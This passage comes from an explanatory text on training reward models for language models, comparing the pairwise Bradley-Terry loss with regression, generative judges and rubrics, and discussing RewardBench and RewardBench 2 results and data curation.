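The usual model may also work better than its assumption suggests. If people choose by regret, fitting summed rewards to their choices gives each action a score that is lower the further the action falls short of the best one. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action still behaves optimally, but treating the scores as ordinary rewards would be a mistake.

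For a language model that gives a single answer, the two models are equivalent. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. In a longer conversation, the two models can differ because a reply that pleases the user now may make the problem harder to solve later.

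## The pairwise loss compared with other ways of training a reward model

A reward model's quality depends on its loss, its training data and the language model it starts from. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers must keep the other two fixed. Keeping the data fixed is difficult because the pairwise loss needs choices between responses, while regression, a common alternative, needs a numerical rating of each response.

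### Ratings and choices for the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Annotators rated two responses to a prompt on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, which left 6,766 pairs for training.

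Regression trains the model to predict the rating of each response, without comparing responses, by minimizing the squared error. If annotators gave a response 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.4, the loss is 0.36. The scores have a fixed meaning (4 is perfectly helpful, 0 is not helpful), so a developer can compare them across prompts, as long as annotators apply the scale consistently. The best pairwise model in the study had no such scale, and its rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

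All the models in the table started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The test, RewardBench, has 2,985 pairs of responses, and a model should give the better response in each pair a higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Plain pairwise loss | 91.5 |
| Pairwise loss with a margin | 91.5 |
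| Pairwise loss weighted by grade | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then plain pairwise loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then weighted pairwise loss | 93.7 |

The weighted loss multiplies each comparison's loss by its grade m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

−m · ln σ(r_w − r_l).

The weighted loss treats a strong preference as three identical wins. Suppose two comparisons slightly favour A over B and a third strongly favours B. The plain loss puts A's reward ahead by ln 2, or 0.69, while the weighted loss puts B's ahead by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

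Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the choice between regression and the pairwise loss matters little if the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The scores are consistent with this, since the best regression and pairwise models differ by only 0.3 points and sampling error is roughly half a point. The plain pairwise loss trails regression by 1.5 points, which sampling error is less likely to explain. However, the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which makes small differences less reliable.

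The gain from combining the two methods seems to come from the data in annotators' real choices. When the second stage used choices inferred from the ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. Real choices raised it to 93.7. They contain information that the ratings lack, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a single network on both losses at once, weighting them equally by default.

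*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that neither the margin nor the weighted loss follows from a model of how people assign grades. It proposes *ordinal regression*, in which the probability of each grade depends on the reward gap and on thresholds learned from the data. For example, suppose a labeler calls A much better when the reward gap plus random noise exceeds 2, and slightly better when that sum is between 0 and 2. With logistic noise and a true gap of 1, the labeler calls A much better 27 per cent of the time and slightly better 46 per cent of the time. Together these make 73 per cent, or σ(1), which is also the probability of preferring A in the Bradley-Terry model.

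The choice of starting model can matter more than the choice of loss. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models. Replacing a Llama 3 model, the usual choice, with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench scores by 3 to 14 per cent.

### Judgements in words

A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and writes which response is better, often after explaining its reasons. Its training usually still uses comparisons, either as examples of correct verdicts or to reward the model for reaching them. This approach suits tasks that require the judge to reason, and a person can read the explanation. It is slower than a pairwise reward model, which needs about as much computation as writing one word fragment, while a written judgement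 may contain hundreds.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained generative models on their comparisons. A model that imitated the annotators' written explanations scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and one that learned only to name the better response scored 90.0. Both did worse than the model trained with the plain pairwise loss. They caution that the data set was small and the explanations had no fixed structure.

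Later comparisons favour generative models more, especially on unfamiliar data. *GRAM* (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same data. The model that output a single score was more accurate on test data similar to its training data, and the generative model was more accurate on other data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which both kinds started from the same language model and picked the best of 16 answers to school maths problems. The generative model picked a correct answer 93.4 per cent of the time, and the single-score model did so 91.0 per cent of the time. Small models may not benefit. *Think Twice* (2025) found that those trained to reason before judging did worse than even the weaker reward models that only output a score.

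Some of the advantage may come from seeing both items together. *Robometer* (2026), a study of reward models for robots, compared the pairwise loss with a network that takes in two videos together and predicts which one people prefer, without generating text. On unfamiliar data, the network did better than the pairwise loss on measures of how well the rewards matched the robot's progress (0.948 versus 0.862) and of ranking quality (0.655 versus 0.325). But seeing both items together does not always give an advantage, since the text model that only named the better response also read both and did worse than the pairwise loss.

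A model can reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore rewards a generative model for both sound reasoning and correct verdicts, and reports gains of more than 7 per cent on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements. Rewarding only the reasoning did not work, because the model's verdicts then contradicted it.

The Bradley-Terry likelihood can also train a model that writes out its reasoning about each response separately before scoring it. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) treats this reasoning as an unobserved variable, so the likelihood of a choice is the average of σ(score gap) over the reasoning the model might produce.

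### Counting wins again

A reward model that ranks responses better doesn't necessarily train a better policy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a generative reward model and a pairwise one from the same 3-billion-parameter language model and the same data. The generative model ranked responses much better, but its advantage largely disappeared when they used each model to train a policy.

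They blame the usual way of turning verdicts into rewards, which is to use the probability that the model assigns to "A is better". Once the model has written out its reasoning, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, however small the difference in quality. They instead sample several responses to a prompt, have the model compare them with one another, and reward each response in proportion to its number of wins. This brings back the point totals that Zermelo set out to replace, but it gives an unbeaten response a finite reward. If the verdicts form a cycle, the method looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts.

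The trained policy scored 41.3 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with rewards based on rankings, up from 35.8 per cent with rewards based on probabilities. In this benchmark, a language model compares the policy's responses with another model's. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also claim that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another. This is doubtful when the verdicts are consistent, because four responses then receive 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins whether the best one is slightly or vastly better than the rest. Bradley-Terry rewards can express that difference if the comparisons are varied enough to measure it.

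### Rubrics and automatic checks

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, such as "names the correct drug" or "warns about side effects". A judge, usually a language model, checks a response against each one, and the reward is a total or weighted average of the results. This suits tasks whose requirements an expert can write down but a program cannot check. This method needs no comparisons, though they can help to train the judge. Rubrics can also improve comparisons. Annotators for one recent data set, discussed below, produced more useful labels for pairs when they had written criteria for each prompt.

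For some tasks a program can check the answer, either by comparing a maths result with the known solution or by running code against tests. The reward then requires no comparisons or learned reward model, so a policy cannot exploit a reward model's errors, although it may still exploit gaps in the tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, point out that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, which leaves a large role for learned rewards.

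Checking only the final answer also doesn't assess the steps the policy took to reach it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution and so can locate a mistake. Labels for final answers take less work to collect than labels for each step.

Comparisons can supplement automatic checks. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with programs that carry out software tasks. It groups the attempts at a task by outcome, compares attempts within each group and fits a Bradley-Terry score to each attempt. Two attempts that both pass the tests can therefore receive different rewards. A penalty on large scores keeps the scores of unbeaten attempts finite. The method pairs attempts in rounds, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, so eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of 28.

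### RewardBench 2

By 2025 the best models scored above 90 on the original RewardBench, and further gains on it often did not carry over to other tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time.

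The benchmark covers six areas. "Precise instructions" includes requests such as answering without the letter u, and "focus" tests whether a model can recognize off-topic answers. "Ties" uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on "ties" if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the differences among the correct answers.

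The table shows three of the highest-scoring models in the 2025 results, and a larger pairwise model that Malik and colleagues trained themselves.

| | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | LMUnit, 72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Malik and colleagues' model, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | pairwise loss | judge with rubrics | general language model as judge | pairwise loss |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
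| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.1 |

A pairwise model with 8 billion parameters came first, ahead of much larger judges. The plain loss can therefore produce a leading reward model, but this result doesn't show that it is the best loss, because the models also differ in data and size. The two pairwise models are eight points apart, and the better one leads each judge by less than that.

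Gemini's lead in maths fits the idea that written reasoning helps when a judge must work out the answer. JudgeBench results partly support this. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, scored 89.8 on reasoning and 100 on coding, while the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 75.5 and 78.6. But the Skywork model scored slightly higher in maths and much higher on knowledge questions (76.6 against 67.5).

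### Better comparisons

Skywork-Reward-V2 owes its position mainly to its data. Liu and colleagues used only the pairwise loss. They had examined several reward models derived from one 27-billion-parameter model, and none of the versions with a modified loss matched the original's average score across benchmarks. (They note that this may not hold for other models.)

The researchers gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources. Annotators checked a small portion, using search engines for factual claims and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already checked. For the remaining pairs, the researchers kept labels that agreed with their current reward model and had language models judge the rest again. This left 26 million pairs.

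The group's previous 8-billion-parameter model, also from the Llama 3.1 family, scored 71.8 on RewardBench 2, about 12 points lower. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting model. In an early version of the project, a model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

How people labelled the pairs also mattered. The starting model averaged 71.0 across benchmarks. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. Adding a description of the task and criteria for judging it gave 72.1, and the full procedure with outside tools gave 74.2.

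Reversing the labels of some discarded pairs and adding them back raised the RewardBench 2 score from 84.1 to 86.5, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. However, this kind of filtering cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correctly recorded but unusual preference. It works well on benchmarks with correct answers, but it makes the rewards less informative about questions on which people disagree.

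### From benchmark scores to trained policies

A reward model's benchmark score matters only if it predicts how useful the model will be. Malik and colleagues tested this for two uses. In the first, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

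The second use was training a policy with PPO, which they tried with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests, and a version trained with DPO on the same comparisons reached 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they started from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy did. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the leading model itself. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a similar problem with the original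 RewardBench, where higher scores among top models went with worse trained policies.

The reinforcement learning method can also matter more than a few points of reward-model accuracy. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their best reward model to train the same policy with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that they ran with four sampled responses per prompt. The policy scored 55.7 on the ArenaHard test before this training, 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after REINFORCE. The REINFORCE policy also wrote longer responses, but it still had a large lead on a test that corrects for length.

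### Published practice

NVIDIA released the reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference in 2024 and Skywork released its series in 2025, both with descriptions of the loss and the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the Bradley-Terry objective the most common one for reward models. These sources cover published methods and are weak evidence of how much any particular company relies on comparisons for its commercial models. Even a company that reports using the loss may depend on it for only part of the training, since a developer can use automatic checks for maths and code, rubrics for specialist advice and a pairwise reward model for everything else.
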